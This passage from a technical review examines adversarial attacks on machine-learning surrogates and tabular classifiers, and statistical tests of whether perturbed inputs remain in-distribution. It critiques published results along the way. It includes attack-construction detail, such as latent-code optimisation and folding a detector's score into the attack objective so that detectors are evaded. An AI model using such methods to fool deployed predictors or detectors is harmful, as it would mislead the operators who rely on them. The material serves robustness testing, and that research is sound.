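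Kobayashi and colleagues did run new simulations for a related test, covering 50 cases with the inlet velocity, inlet temperature and peak flux set about 15% outside their training ranges. The error of their own surrogate, a different design also called MIMONet, rose only from 0.95% to 1.75%. These inputs fail a range check, but each profile is still a sine curve. The small rise in error suggests that keeping the inputs consistent with one another matters more than keeping each one in range.

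### The case for the attack

The researchers can reasonably answer some of this, because they designed the attack to represent a faulty sensor, a wrongly set valve or a corrupted data transmission. If a sensor reports 4.77 metres per second while the fluid enters at 4.0, the real flow has not changed, so the correct answer is still the flow for the clean input. The clean prediction is a good substitute for that answer because its error is only about 1.5%. A corrupted reading also doesn't have to fit the other readings, so an unusual flux profile is a realistic input.

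This makes the attack a valid test of the whole monitoring system, and it supports the researchers' advice to protect the two inlet sensors in particular. The attack is weaker evidence about the surrogates, because the original simulator would also return the wrong flow if given the wrong inlet velocity. If the sensors can produce an impossible flux profile, an operator can detect it by fitting a sine curve to the 100 readings and looking for points that do not fit. The researchers recommend checking whether inputs are consistent with each other.

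A wrongly set valve is a different case, because it changes the real flow. The clean prediction is then no longer the correct answer.

The study also includes a proof that accurate surrogates must be vulnerable. As a surrogate gets closer to the real system, including in how it responds to small changes, the largest change an attack can cause approaches the real system's response. The researchers regard this as an unavoidable drawback of accuracy. But even a perfect surrogate would count as vulnerable under their measure, which is a reason to compare predictions with new simulations instead.

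The paper's strongest evidence that something is wrong with the surrogates is that the four disagree. Between 2% and 6% of one-input attacks on S-DeepONet succeeded when reused against the other surrogates, compared with 83% on S-DeepONet itself. All four imitate the same simulator, so they cannot all be right if their responses to the same input differ widely. The success rates don't show how widely they differ, since a 31% change in one surrogate would count as a success and a 29% change in another as a failure.

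### The April 2026 follow-up

Roy and colleagues state that when the simulator receives the same perturbed input, its solution stays close to the original one, while the surrogate's prediction moves far away. They base this on continuous dependence, the mathematical property that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the solution. Their argument is plausible for one altered flux value, but it doesn't cover a 19% increase in inlet velocity, which is not small. They report no new simulations of the heat exchanger.

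They did run the simulator on perturbed inputs for a simpler problem, the viscous Burgers' equation:

$$u_t+u\,u_x=\nu\,u_{xx}$$

The subscripts mark derivatives with respect to time t and position x. The equation describes a wave u that steepens as it moves along a line, while the viscosity ν smooths it out. The surrogate takes the wave's initial shape at 64 points and predicts its shape one unit of time later. The attack is neither sparse nor especially small. It adds a smooth bump up to 0.3 high, which is 30–60% of a typical wave's peak, and the bump covers about 20 of the 64 points.

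Roy and colleagues tested two defences. In active learning, they repeatedly attack the surrogate, simulate inputs like those that caused errors, and add these inputs and the simulator's outputs to the training data. The other defence is a denoising layer that compresses the 64 input values to 32 and expands them again, which should remove unusual detail. Every version could use 600 simulations. The table shows the errors measured against the simulator.

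| Training inputs | Denoising layer | Error on clean inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth waves only | No | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| 60% with random bumps | No | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Smooth waves only | Yes | 2.59% | 2.64% |
| Active learning | No | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Active learning | Yes | 1.21% | 0.83% |

The 12.15% is a real error because it compares the prediction with the simulator's output for the perturbed input. A surrogate can therefore fail in the way the March study describes, though here the problem was different and the error smaller. Training on random bumps, without any attack, reduced the error to 4.53%, so much of the original weakness probably came from inputs unlike the training data.

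The best result, an error of 0.83% under attack, looks too low because the error on clean inputs is 1.21%. The attack allows a bump of zero height, which leaves the input unchanged, so the error under attack should be at least as high as the error on clean inputs. The two figures may come from different test waves, or the search may have missed the worst case.

Roy and colleagues call the results preliminary. Each figure comes from a single training run on one simple equation, and they used the same kind of attack to produce the training data and to test the result. They name the heat exchanger as a natural next target.

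## Testing whether perturbed inputs are in-distribution

The researchers published the formula for their heat exchanger flux profiles, so a reader can tell which inputs are out of distribution. Testers rarely have such a formula and must judge from a sample of real inputs whether a perturbed input could have come from the same distribution.

A test for this gives each input a score, which is higher the less the input resembles the sample, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The test can flag a clean input (a false alarm) or let an abnormal one pass (a miss). Its power is the share of abnormal inputs it flags. The whole procedure has six steps:

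1. Choose the reference population, meaning the real inputs that the perturbed ones should resemble.
2. Divide the reference data into three parts: one to fit the tests, one to set thresholds and one to check the false-alarm rate.
3. Choose the tests before looking at the attack's results.
4. Set each threshold on the second part.
5. Score the third part, the perturbed inputs, and random changes that match the attack's in number and size.
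6. Score inputs known to be abnormal, and report the false-alarm and miss rates beside the attack's flag rate.

### Choosing the reference data

The reference inputs should come from the same design family and operating regime as the clean inputs. If the reference set is too broad, the test will be too lenient, because a setting that is impossible for one machine may be normal for another. For congestion, even a layout of a different chip may be too different to use as a reference. Hu and colleagues report that their predictor still has difficulty with unseen designs unless they first fine-tune it on a few examples.

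Clean and perturbed inputs also need the same processing. If the clean layouts store cell positions rounded to permitted sites and the perturbed ones store them to eight decimal places, a test may detect only the difference in rounding.

When inputs come in groups, such as many transactions by one customer, the way the tester splits the data affects how well a detector scores. *CCD* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors for tabular foundation models, which predict on a new table without retraining. A random split puts rows from the same customer or seller on both sides, so the clean test rows look familiar. When those rows were replaced with rows from new groups, every detector's AUROC, the chance that an abnormal row scores higher than a normal one, fell by 5 to 16 percentage points.

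The remedy is to hold out whole groups. Wu and colleagues divide the groups into up to five sets, remove one set at a time, and score its rows against the remaining sets. The results show what scores to expect for normal rows from an unfamiliar group, and a tester can use them to set the threshold.

The right split depends on the claim. CircuitNet's 10,242 layouts come from only six designs. A random split tests whether a perturbed layout resembles other layouts of the same design, which is the relevant comparison if the attack starts from those designs. Testing whether it resembles a layout of a new design requires holding out whole designs, and six are too few to set a reliable threshold.

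### Ranges and Mahalanobis distance

The simplest test measures how far each feature lies from its mean mⱼ in standard deviations σⱼ, and takes the largest result:

$$s(x)=\max_j \frac{|x_j-m_j|}{\sigma_j}$$

A single threshold on this maximum controls the false-alarm rate. Separate thresholds, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, on 100 independent features would flag 99% of clean inputs. The range test detects corrupted values and wrong units but misses every unusual combination of ordinary values. Most attacks already clip each feature to its range, so their results nearly always pass.

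The Mahalanobis distance can catch unusual combinations. For any number of features, its square is

$$D^2(x)=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Here μ is the mean of the reference data and Σ their full covariance matrix, which holds every feature's variance and every pair's covariance.

With few inputs or nearly dependent features, the sample covariance S has no inverse or an unstable one. Shrinkage fixes this by mixing S with a simpler matrix, such as its own diagonal:

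$$\Sigma_\lambda=(1-\lambda)S+\lambda\,\mathrm{diag}(S)$$

A larger λ makes the inverse more stable but weakens the correlations. For the two pipe sensors, λ = 0.5 lowers the D² of the pair (1, −1) from 40 to 3.8, so the pair passes even after the tester recalibrates the threshold to about 5.2.

The Mahalanobis distance also misses curved relationships. For the same 1-ohm resistor, with currents spread evenly from 0 to 10 amperes, the impossible reading of 5 amperes and 40 watts has a D² of 0.8, while the genuine reading of 5 amperes and 25 watts has a D² of 1.25. The impossible reading counts as more typical because it lies closer to the straight line that best fits the curve.

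### Nearest neighbours and reconstruction

A nearest-neighbour test handles curves better. It scales the features and averages the distance from an input to its k closest reference inputs:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert x-x_{(i)}\rVert$$

With 1,000 reference readings from the resistor, a genuine reading usually has its ten nearest neighbours within a few hundredths of a standard deviation. The reading of 5 amperes and 40 watts is about 0.35 standard deviations from the curve, so the test flags it. The tester has to keep the fitting and threshold data separate here, because an input scored against a set that contains it would be its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero.

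This test is weak at detecting changes to a few features among many. For 50 independent features with unit variance, the squared distance between two real rows averages 100, with a standard deviation of 20. Moving one feature by three standard deviations adds about 9 to the squared distance, well within the ordinary variation.

Good benchmark results don't remove this concern. In *MacrOData*, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) examined ADBench, the usual collection of 57 datasets for comparing outlier detectors. They concluded that its outliers mostly resemble random noise in all the features at once, which suits nearest-neighbour methods. They inferred this from the mathematics of the methods that do well, so their evidence is indirect. If they are right, a detector's high rank on ADBench is little evidence that it can detect an attack that alters three features out of 50.

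Reconstruction tests look for broken relationships more directly. A function h compresses the input to a few numbers, g expands these again, and the score is the part of the input that is lost:

$$s(x)=\lVert x-g(h(x))\rVert$$

The simplest version, principal component analysis, keeps the few directions in which the reference data vary most. One direction is enough for the heat exchanger's flux profiles because they are all multiples of the same sine curve. With sensor noise of 100 W/m² at each of the 100 points, a clean profile has a reconstruction error of about 1,000. If an attack raises the last value from 0 to 6,285, the error rises to about 6,400.

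But a sine curve that peaks at 40,000 W/m², twice the highest peak in training, has a reconstruction error of only about 1,000 because it lies exactly along the retained direction. A reconstruction test therefore also needs a range check on the compressed values. Neural networks can compress curved relationships too, but they may learn to reproduce inputs unlike any in the reference data.

For inputs that are functions, such as temperature profiles, a tester can also compare how much of the variation lies at each spatial frequency in the perturbed and training inputs. According to *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition* (2026), a surrogate can fail badly when inputs concentrate at frequencies that the training data hardly covered, even if its ordinary test scores are excellent. A change to a single point spreads its energy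 evenly over all frequencies, so it stands out at high frequencies when the real profiles are smooth.

### Learned densities

A more ambitious approach trains a generative model to estimate the probability density p(x) of the reference data and uses −log p(x) as the score. In principle, this accounts for curves, clusters and any other dependence, but a high estimated density doesn't guarantee that an input resembles the training data.

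Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that generative models of the time could assign higher likelihood to images unlike their training data than to new images from the same dataset. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on pictures of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the house numbers were favoured by about 3,300 bits per image on average. Pictures of a single colour were rated more likely still, at 0.589. Two other types of model also favoured unfamiliar images.

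A simple case explains much of it. Suppose the data have d independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, so that

$$-\log p(x)=\tfrac12\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_j^2+\text{constant}$$

The sum is close to d for a real input when d is large. An input with every feature at its mean has a sum of 0 and the highest possible density, but real inputs almost never look like that. Foreign inputs with the same means and half the variance also score as more likely than real ones. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the house numbers had roughly the same mean as the photographs and a smaller variance. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the problem as most pronounced when the foreign data are simpler than the training data.

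This matters for engineering data because an attack may flatten an array or empty part of it. One remedy is to flag inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as those with unusually low likelihood. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) built a test on this idea that detected the out-of-distribution images in several of the difficult cases, but not all. The same precaution applies to the Mahalanobis distance, D. With 100 normally distributed features, only 2.5% of real inputs have a D² below 74, so a D² of 10 is a warning sign.

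Newer generative models still have this problem. Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, trained a diffusion model on simulated fluid flows. The likelihood of the input alone didn't track the surrogate's error. The diffusion model assigned the highest likelihoods to a set of flows from outside the training distribution, on which the surrogate made large errors.

Raonić and colleagues therefore score the input together with the surrogate's prediction ŷ:

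$$\log p(x,\hat y)=\log p(x)+\log p(\hat y\mid x)$$

The method flags a case if this value is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median for 32 training samples. If the values were normally distributed, the false-alarm rate would be about 7%. The method correctly separated large errors from small ones in 94.7% of cases on the mixed fluid flows and 85.5% on a wave problem.

That helps an operator decide when to distrust a surrogate, but it doesn't establish whether an input is in-distribution. For that, a tester has to score the input alone. If an attack makes the prediction wrong, the second term can fall even when the perturbed input is ordinary, and a flag would then reflect the prediction error rather than an abnormal input. The predictor's own confidence is also unsuitable, because the attack is designed to change the predictor's output. The output check in the heat-exchanger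 study has the same limitation.

### Tests that judge a whole batch

Two-sample tests compare a batch of perturbed inputs with a batch of clean ones. The most common in this field uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\big[k(x,x')+k(y,y')-2\,k(x,y)\big]$$

Here x and x′ are two clean inputs, and y and y′ are two perturbed ones. The kernel k measures similarity. A Gaussian kernel, for example, is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. If clean and perturbed inputs come from the same distribution, inputs are as similar across the batches as within them, and the result is 0.

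An estimate from a finite sample will differ a little from 0, so the tester needs a threshold. In a permutation test, the tester pools both batches, splits the pool at random into two new batches and recomputes the estimate. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the threshold is the value that only 5% of the recomputed estimates exceed.

A test result for a batch doesn't apply to the individual inputs in it. Suppose an attack sets the heat exchanger's inlet velocity to 4.77 metres per second in 100 test cases. Each input is ordinary, but a random sample would never contain 100 identical velocities, so the test correctly rejects the batch. Any attack that changes inputs mostly in certain directions will tend to produce such a pattern. Conversely, a few impossible inputs among many ordinary ones may not shift the average enough for the test to detect them.

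Early results with MMD on perturbed data conflicted. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) usually needed only 50 to 100 inputs to detect a perturbed batch, including on two non-image datasets. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) repeated the test with a stronger attack on small colour photographs, and the test failed to detect the attack even with 10,000 images.

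Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, traced the failure partly to the Gaussian kernel. It weighs raw pixel differences uniformly, and earlier users had not tuned its width to improve the test's power. They compared images by features from inside a trained classifier rather than by raw pixels, and this much more reliably detected all six kinds of attack they tried.

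Gao and colleagues also found that the false-alarm rate can exceed 5% if an attacker makes four versions of the same image, because the permutation threshold assumes that the inputs in a batch are independent. They correct for this with the wild bootstrap, a resampling method for dependent data. A tester who controls the attack can more simply use one perturbed version per clean input and compare it with clean inputs other than the originals.

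Two of the tested variants, one built on Mahalanobis distances, flagged clean images far more often than the intended 5%. High detection rates from such a test would be uninformative, which is why the third part of the reference data is necessary.

Detection still depends on batch size. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that an MMD test with classifier features flagged 91% of batches of 100 perturbed images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. MMD mainly detects a shift in the average, so they instead measured how widely the features spread and how they react to small random noise. These two measures detected almost every attack at moderate strength, even with batches of ten. They point out that harmless changes in the data can also trigger such tests. These results all concern images, so the same batch sizes may not apply to layouts or tables.

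### What a 7% flag rate means

To set a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate for a single-input test, the tester scores the second part of the reference data and picks the value that 5% of the scores exceed. With 1,000 inputs, sampling error will usually leave the true false-alarm rate between about 3.7% and 6.4%. Running several tests on each input requires stricter thresholds, because five independent tests at 5% each would together flag 23% of clean inputs. Setting each of the five at 1% keeps the combined rate at or below 5%.

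Suppose the test then flags 50 of 1,000 fresh clean inputs (5%) and 70 of 1,000 perturbed ones (7%). If the two sets are independent, the difference of 2 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 4.1 points. This is weak evidence that the attack makes inputs less typical, and chance could explain the difference.

If the perturbed inputs are altered versions of the same 1,000 clean inputs, the tester can learn more by comparing each clean input with its altered version. For example, the test might flag 45 inputs both before and after the attack, 5 only before and 25 only after. If the attack had no effect on typicality, the 30 inputs whose result changed should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would have a probability of about 0.0003. With paired inputs, the same 7% flagged after the attack would therefore be strong evidence of an effect.

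Neither calculation shows that 93% of the perturbed inputs are in-distribution. Let α be the false-alarm rate, β the power and π the share of perturbed inputs that are truly abnormal. The expected flag rate f is then

$$f=\alpha(1-\pi)+\beta\pi,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{f-\alpha}{\beta-\alpha}$$

The table applies this to the example. The last column uses the upper end of the confidence interval and treats the power as exactly known.

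| Power of the test | Estimated share of abnormal inputs | Share at the upper end of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 5% |
| 50% | 4% | 9% |
| 25% | 10% | 20% |
| 7% | 100% | 100% |

A 7% flag rate is therefore compatible with almost no abnormal inputs or with nothing but abnormal inputs, depending on the power.

The overall rate can also hide that successful attacks are flagged more often than failed ones. Suppose the attack fooled the predictor on 200 of the 1,000 inputs, and 50 of the 70 flagged inputs were among those 200. The test then flagged 25% of the successes but only 2.5% of the failures. The tester should therefore report the successes separately, as in the In-Distribution Success Rate discussed in the next section.

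### Measuring power with abnormal inputs

To measure the test's power, the tester needs inputs that are certainly abnormal and whose changes are similar in number and size to the attack's. For tables, one way to make them is to replace a few fields in a row with values from another row, so that every value is real but the combination may not be. The tester should choose fields known to depend on each other, because swapping unrelated fields can produce an ordinary row.

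Simulations allow finer control over the shift. *From Theory to Application* (2025), an introduction to neural operators, generates two sets of out-of-distribution inputs by changing the parameters of the random process behind the training data, with the second set further from the training data than the first. On the second set, the surrogates' errors exceeded 100% for one physical problem and 50% for the other two. A tester could score such sets in order of distance to find how far the inputs must move before a test detects the shift. But detecting large shifts like these is little evidence that a test can detect a small, sparse change.

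The heat exchanger shows how quickly statistical power can fall. Suppose an attack changes one flux value at the end of the wall, and the sensors have normally distributed noise of 100 W/m². The table compares the Mahalanobis test on all 102 inputs with a second test, which predicts each input from the other 101 and uses only the largest error, measured relative to the usual error for that input. Both tests have a 5% false-alarm rate, and the figures are rough calculations.

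| Change to one flux value | Power of the Mahalanobis test | Power of the largest-error test |
|---|---|---|
| 200 W/m² | 9% | 11% |
| 500 W/m² | 49% | 94% |
| 1,000 W/m² | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The Mahalanobis test adds up the variation in all 102 inputs, so variation in the others can hide a moderate change to one. The other test is better suited to sparse attacks. Neither is much use at 200 W/m², where altered profiles pass almost as often as clean ones.

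The strength of the evidence from a single pass is the ratio of those two probabilities:

$$\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{abnormal})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{normal})}=\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

Passing a test with 95% power divides the odds that the input is abnormal by 19, while passing one with 9% power barely changes them. A p-value above the chosen significance level only means that the test detected no difference between two samples, although Gao and colleagues describe such samples as coming from the same distribution.

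Matched random changes also help show whether the search or merely the size of the changes makes inputs abnormal. If the test flags attacked and randomly changed inputs equally often, the search adds nothing unusual by that measure. If it flags both often but only the attacked inputs cause prediction errors, abnormality alone doesn't explain those errors. The random changes have to match the sizes the attack used, because an attack often pushes values to their limits.

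There seem to be no published studies that apply such tests to perturbed chip layouts. One obstacle is the number of features: a 256 by 256 congestion or density map has 65,536 values, while CircuitNet averages about 1,700 layouts per design, far too few to estimate a full covariance matrix without heavy shrinkage. A tester could instead score small patches of each map, or summaries such as the number of overlapping cells and the widths of nets. The random cell moves in Holtz and Cheng's congestion attack already provide a matched control.

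### Attacks that know the test

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors that had seemed to work and found that all of them failed once the attack took them into account. An attacker can add the detector's score to the quantity the attack minimises, and so search for inputs that fool both the predictor and the detector. Those detectors date from 2017 and are now outdated, but evaluating a detector still requires testing it against attacks that take it into account.

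Some later tests have resisted such attacks in their designers' own experiments. Gao and colleagues tried to fool the classifier and lower the MMD score at the same time, and their test still detected the resulting images. But only 61% of these images fooled the classifier, compared with 89% when the attack tried only to lower the MMD score. An attack that also tries to fool the classifier should do so more often, so the combined search may have been weak. Zhou and colleagues also report that their test withstood an adaptive attack.

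A similar problem arises without a hostile attacker. If a tester keeps the attack in-distribution by limiting Mahalanobis distance, every perturbed input will pass the Mahalanobis test by construction. The search may have moved to out-of-distribution inputs that this test can't detect, such as the impossible resistor reading between the curve and the straight line. The tester should therefore keep at least one different kind of test, such as a nearest-neighbour test, out of the attack and measure its power separately.

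## Generating perturbations from a learned model of the data

A tester can train a model that produces inputs like the training data and search only among its outputs, instead of changing an input and then testing whether the result is typical. The model is usually an autoencoder, which has the same two parts as a reconstruction test. An encoder compresses the input into a short list of numbers, called the code, and a decoder expands the code back into an input. The attack changes the code and then decodes it.

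For the heat exchanger, an ideal decoder would calculate all the inputs from the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature and the peak heat flux. If an attack raised the peak, the whole flux profile would rise with it and still be a sine curve. For most data, nobody knows such a formula, so the decoder has to learn one from examples.

### Changing the code instead of the row

He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, built an attack of this kind for tables. They use a variational autoencoder, whose encoder turns each row into a normal distribution over codes rather than a single code. Training minimises

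$$\mathcal{L}=\text{reconstruction error}+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}}$$

The reconstruction error measures how much the decoded row differs from the original. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL grows as a row's distribution of codes departs from a standard normal distribution. Penalizing this divergence gathers the codes around zero, so a small move from one code should lead to another realistic row. The last term is the error of a small classifier that predicts the row's label from its code. This classifier is separate from the predictor under attack, and including its error term lowered the squared reconstruction error on all six datasets.

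After training, the attack looks for the change δ to the code that minimises

$$\lambda\,\max\Big(Z_y(\tilde x)-\max_{i\ne y}Z_i(\tilde x)+\kappa,\;0\Big)+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2,\qquad \tilde x=g(z+\delta)$$

Here z is the mean of the row's code distribution, g is the decoder, and Zᵢ is the predictor's score for class i. The first part measures how far the correct class y leads the strongest rival, and it reaches zero once the rival catches up. The margin κ, which would demand a clearer mistake, is 0 in the experiments. The attack proceeds as follows:

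1. Encode the row and set δ to zero.
2. Decode z + δ, run the predictor on the result and calculate the objective.
3. Adjust δ along the gradient, which passes back through the predictor and the decoder.
4. Repeat until δ stops changing or the attack reaches 300 rounds, then decode the final code and pick the most likely category for each categorical field.

If the weight λ is too small, the attack can stop before it changes the prediction. Suppose the correct class leads by 1, and each unit of movement in the code reduces the lead by 1. With λ = 1, the objective after a move of length r is (1 − r) + r², which is lowest at r = 0.5, so the attack stops halfway to the boundary, even though a move slightly longer than 1 would flip the prediction. A weight above 2 would take it to the boundary.

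He and colleagues set λ to 1 for all the main results. In a separate test on the Adult income data, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 increased the success rate from 52% to 67% and the average length of δ from 0.45 to 0.85. They tried no higher weight, so the method may be able to reach higher success rates than they reported.

### Results on six tables

He and colleagues attacked an ordinary neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), a decision tree with gradual instead of sharp splits, and TabTransformer, which uses the attention mechanism of language models to relate the fields to one another. The table compares their attack with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, on the MLP. R² is the share of the numerical fields' variation that survives encoding and decoding. The outlier columns give the share of perturbed rows whose codes fail a Mahalanobis test.

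| Dataset | R² | FGSM success | FGSM outliers | Autoencoder success | Autoencoder outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.97 | 95.8% | 78.2% | 51.0% | 16.5% |
| Phishing | 0.83 | 94.6% | 100% | 98.0% | 17.8% |
| German credit | 0.79 | 98.7% | 78.0% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Electricity | 0.94 | 59.6% | 0% | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| PenDigits | 0.94 | 77.0% | 0% | 90.8% | 5.5% |
| Covertype | 0.97 | 92.4% | 100% | 88.7% | 36.1% |

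On Adult, the autoencoder attack fooled the MLP about half as often as FGSM did and produced far fewer outliers. On Phishing, it did better on both measures. The results also depended on the predictor. On PenDigits, the success rate was 97.4% against TabTransformer but only 53.8% against the soft decision tree.

These success rates come from attacks that were allowed different amounts of change. FGSM could move each field by at most 0.5, while the autoencoder attack had no limit on how much it could change the original fields. He and colleagues describe the 0.5 as half of a feature's range, but they had rescaled the numerical fields to unit variance, so it probably means half a standard deviation.

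They attribute the failure on the German credit data to poor reconstruction, since 1,000 rows are too few to train the autoencoder well. The decoder returned the right category only 74% of the time, so about three of the 11 categorical fields were wrong before the attack changed anything. But reconstruction quality can't be the only influence on success, because Adult had one of the best reconstructions and the second-lowest success rate, while Phishing had the second-worst reconstruction and the highest success rate. A fixed λ may also suit some datasets better than others.

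### Decoded rows can still be abnormal or correctly classified

A decoded row isn't guaranteed to be typical of the data. He et al. also ran PGD on the codes, an approach they adapted from image research. On Adult with the MLP, it succeeded on 59.2% of rows, but 79.4% of the successful rows were outliers, about the same as for FGSM. Their own attack used the same decoder, so the difference must come from how far, and in which direction, each attack moved the code.

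An autoencoder finds a thin surface in the data if its code is much shorter than the row, as on Phishing, where 16 numbers describe 86 fields. But the code for Adult has 16 numbers for a row of only 12 fields, and for Electricity the code and the row both have eight, so these decoders could in principle produce almost any row. Only the divergence term discourages this, and its weight β was just 0.001 for Adult and 0.0001 for Electricity.

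A decoded row may also have a different correct label from the original row. The extra classifier separates the codes by label, so a change that flips the prediction may move the code into another class's region. For example, PenDigits records the path of a pen as someone writes a digit. The attack could move the code for a 4 towards the codes for 9s until the decoder produces a 9, and predicting "9" would then be correct. He and colleagues counted any prediction that differed from the original label as a success and did not relabel the perturbed rows, so some of the 90.8% counted as successes on PenDigits may be correct predictions.

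The decoder only partly ensures validity. Picking the most likely category always gives a permitted one, but the decoder returns numerical fields as unrestricted decimals. It also learns the relationships between fields only approximately, so a decoded total may differ slightly from the sum of its parts. A tester who needs rows to follow the rules exactly would still have to repair or reject those that don't.

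### Why the number of changed fields hardly falls

On Adult, the attack changed an average of 4.66 of the 12 fields. He et al. tried to reduce this number by adding a penalty to the objective, either on the total size of the changes (the ℓ1 norm) or on a smooth approximation of the number of changed fields. The table shows the results for the MLP.

| Penalty | Weight | Success | Fields changed | Total size of the changes |
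|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.0% | 4.66 | 4.45 |
| Total size | 0.1 | 45.8% | 4.59 | 4.27 |
| Total size | 0.5 | 34.8% | 4.53 | 3.53 |
| Total size | 1.0 | 29.0% | 4.55 | 2.55 |
| Approximate count | 0.1 | 52.8% | 4.66 | Not reported |
| Approximate count | 1.0 | 54.0% | 4.88 | Not reported |

The strongest penalty on total size cut the success rate from 51% to 29%, but the number of changed fields fell only from 4.66 to 4.55. He and colleagues explain that the code mixes the fields together, so a small change to the code alters several fields at once.

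Much of the count probably comes from Adult's four numerical fields. The decoder calculates each as a decimal that will almost never match the original value exactly, so these four would count as changed in nearly every row, even with δ = 0. The eight categorical fields would then average only 0.66 changes, and no penalty on the size of changes could bring the total much below four. Rounding whole-number fields such as age, and ignoring changes smaller than the usual reconstruction error, would give a more informative count.

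As published, the approximate count adds up σ(20|x̃ᵢ − xᵢ| − 0.1) over the fields, where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. An unchanged field already scores 0.475, and a field that changes by 0.5 scores almost exactly 1. Beyond that the curve is nearly flat, so the gradient does almost nothing to shrink a large change.

He and colleagues also tried to undo individual changes after a successful attack while keeping the prediction wrong. This reduced the number of changed fields in only one case across all the datasets and predictors, and they infer that most of the changes are essential to the attack. With κ = 0, however, the attack minimizes the change needed to flip the prediction. The altered rows therefore lie close to the class boundary, and undoing even a minor change may flip the prediction back. A larger κ would leave more room to undo changes.

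The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much sparsity weakens an attack that stays near real data. Sparsity and staying near real data still conflict where fields depend on one another, as the heat exchanger's flux values do. A tester who wants both could limit the number of underlying quantities that change, such as velocity or peak flux, instead of the number of inputs. This requires a latent code whose entries have known meanings, which an ordinary autoencoder does not provide.

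### The In-Distribution Success Rate

To combine effectiveness and plausibility in one figure, He and colleagues introduced the In-Distribution Success Rate (IDSR). ASR is the attack success rate and Oᵣ the outlier rate:

$$\mathrm{IDSR}=\mathrm{ASR}\times(1-O_r)$$

They define Oᵣ as the share of all perturbed rows that are outliers. Multiplying the success rate by 1 − Oᵣ therefore gives the share of rows that are both successful and in-distribution only if success and outlier status are unrelated. Suppose an attack succeeds on 50 of 100 rows, and those 50 are the only outliers. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, but no row is both successful and in-distribution. If the 50 outliers are instead the failed attempts, the true figure is 50%, but the formula still gives 25%.

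The published values seem to avoid this error, because the outlier rates fit a count among successful rows only. On Adult, 51.0% of 500 rows is 255 successes. The outlier rate of 16.5% matches 42 of those 255, whereas 16.5% of all 500 rows would be 82.5, which is not a whole number. The remaining 213 successes are 42.6% of the 500 rows, exactly the published IDSR. Anyone who applies the definition as written could still get a different result. Dividing the number of rows that both fool the predictor and pass the test by the number of rows attacked removes the ambiguity.

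By this measure, the attack was not always the best of the three that work on codes. On Adult with the MLP, it scored 42.6%, while an attack called DeltaZ scored 50.0%. DeltaZ multiplies the entries of the code instead of adding to them, and it works only when there are two classes.

### The autoencoder as its own judge

The outlier test uses the encoder's codes rather than the rows themselves. For attacks such as FGSM, this presumably means running the perturbed row through the encoder and measuring how far its code lies from the average code. The test would then miss any change that the encoder discards.

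For example, suppose an autoencoder encodes the two pipe sensors' readings as one number, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which captures most of the variation because the readings nearly always agree. The impossible reading (1, −1) gets the code 0, the same as a reading of exactly average temperature on both sensors. It therefore passes a test on the code with the best possible score, although its squared Mahalanobis distance in the original readings is 40. A reconstruction test would catch it, because the code decodes to (0, 0).

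This may explain why the test flagged almost none of FGSM's results on PenDigits. FGSM changes each of the 16 pen coordinates there by up to half a standard deviation, and the encoder keeps only eight numbers. The test also flagged none of FGSM's successful rows on Electricity for any of the three predictors. In *TabAttackBench*, He and colleagues instead define distance in the original fields, so a change that an encoder would discard still counts.

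The threshold may also be wrong. The autoencoder study prints the test as D > χ², which compares the distance with a limit meant for its square, whereas *TabAttackBench* prints D² > χ². For a code of eight numbers, the limit is 15.5. The correct test would flag any code whose distance exceeds √15.5, or about 3.9, but the printed version would flag only those whose distance exceeds 15.5, about four times as far.

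The Electricity results give some reason to suspect that the program used the loose version. If the codes are normally distributed, a correct 95% limit should flag about 5% of unaltered rows. The test flagged none of the 298 rows on which FGSM fooled the MLP, although about 15 flags would be expected even from unaltered rows. Codes that aren't normally distributed could also explain this. He and colleagues have released their code, so a tester can check the comparison there before relying on any of these outlier rates.

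Adding a reconstruction test would help against FGSM but would be of little use for assessing the autoencoder attack, because the decoder produced those rows and will usually reproduce them well. A fairer comparison would evaluate every attack with a test that doesn't use the autoencoder, such as nearest neighbours in the original fields. Published results from such a comparison would show how much of the advantage in outlier rates comes from the attack and how much from the test used to measure it.

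### Models with directed links

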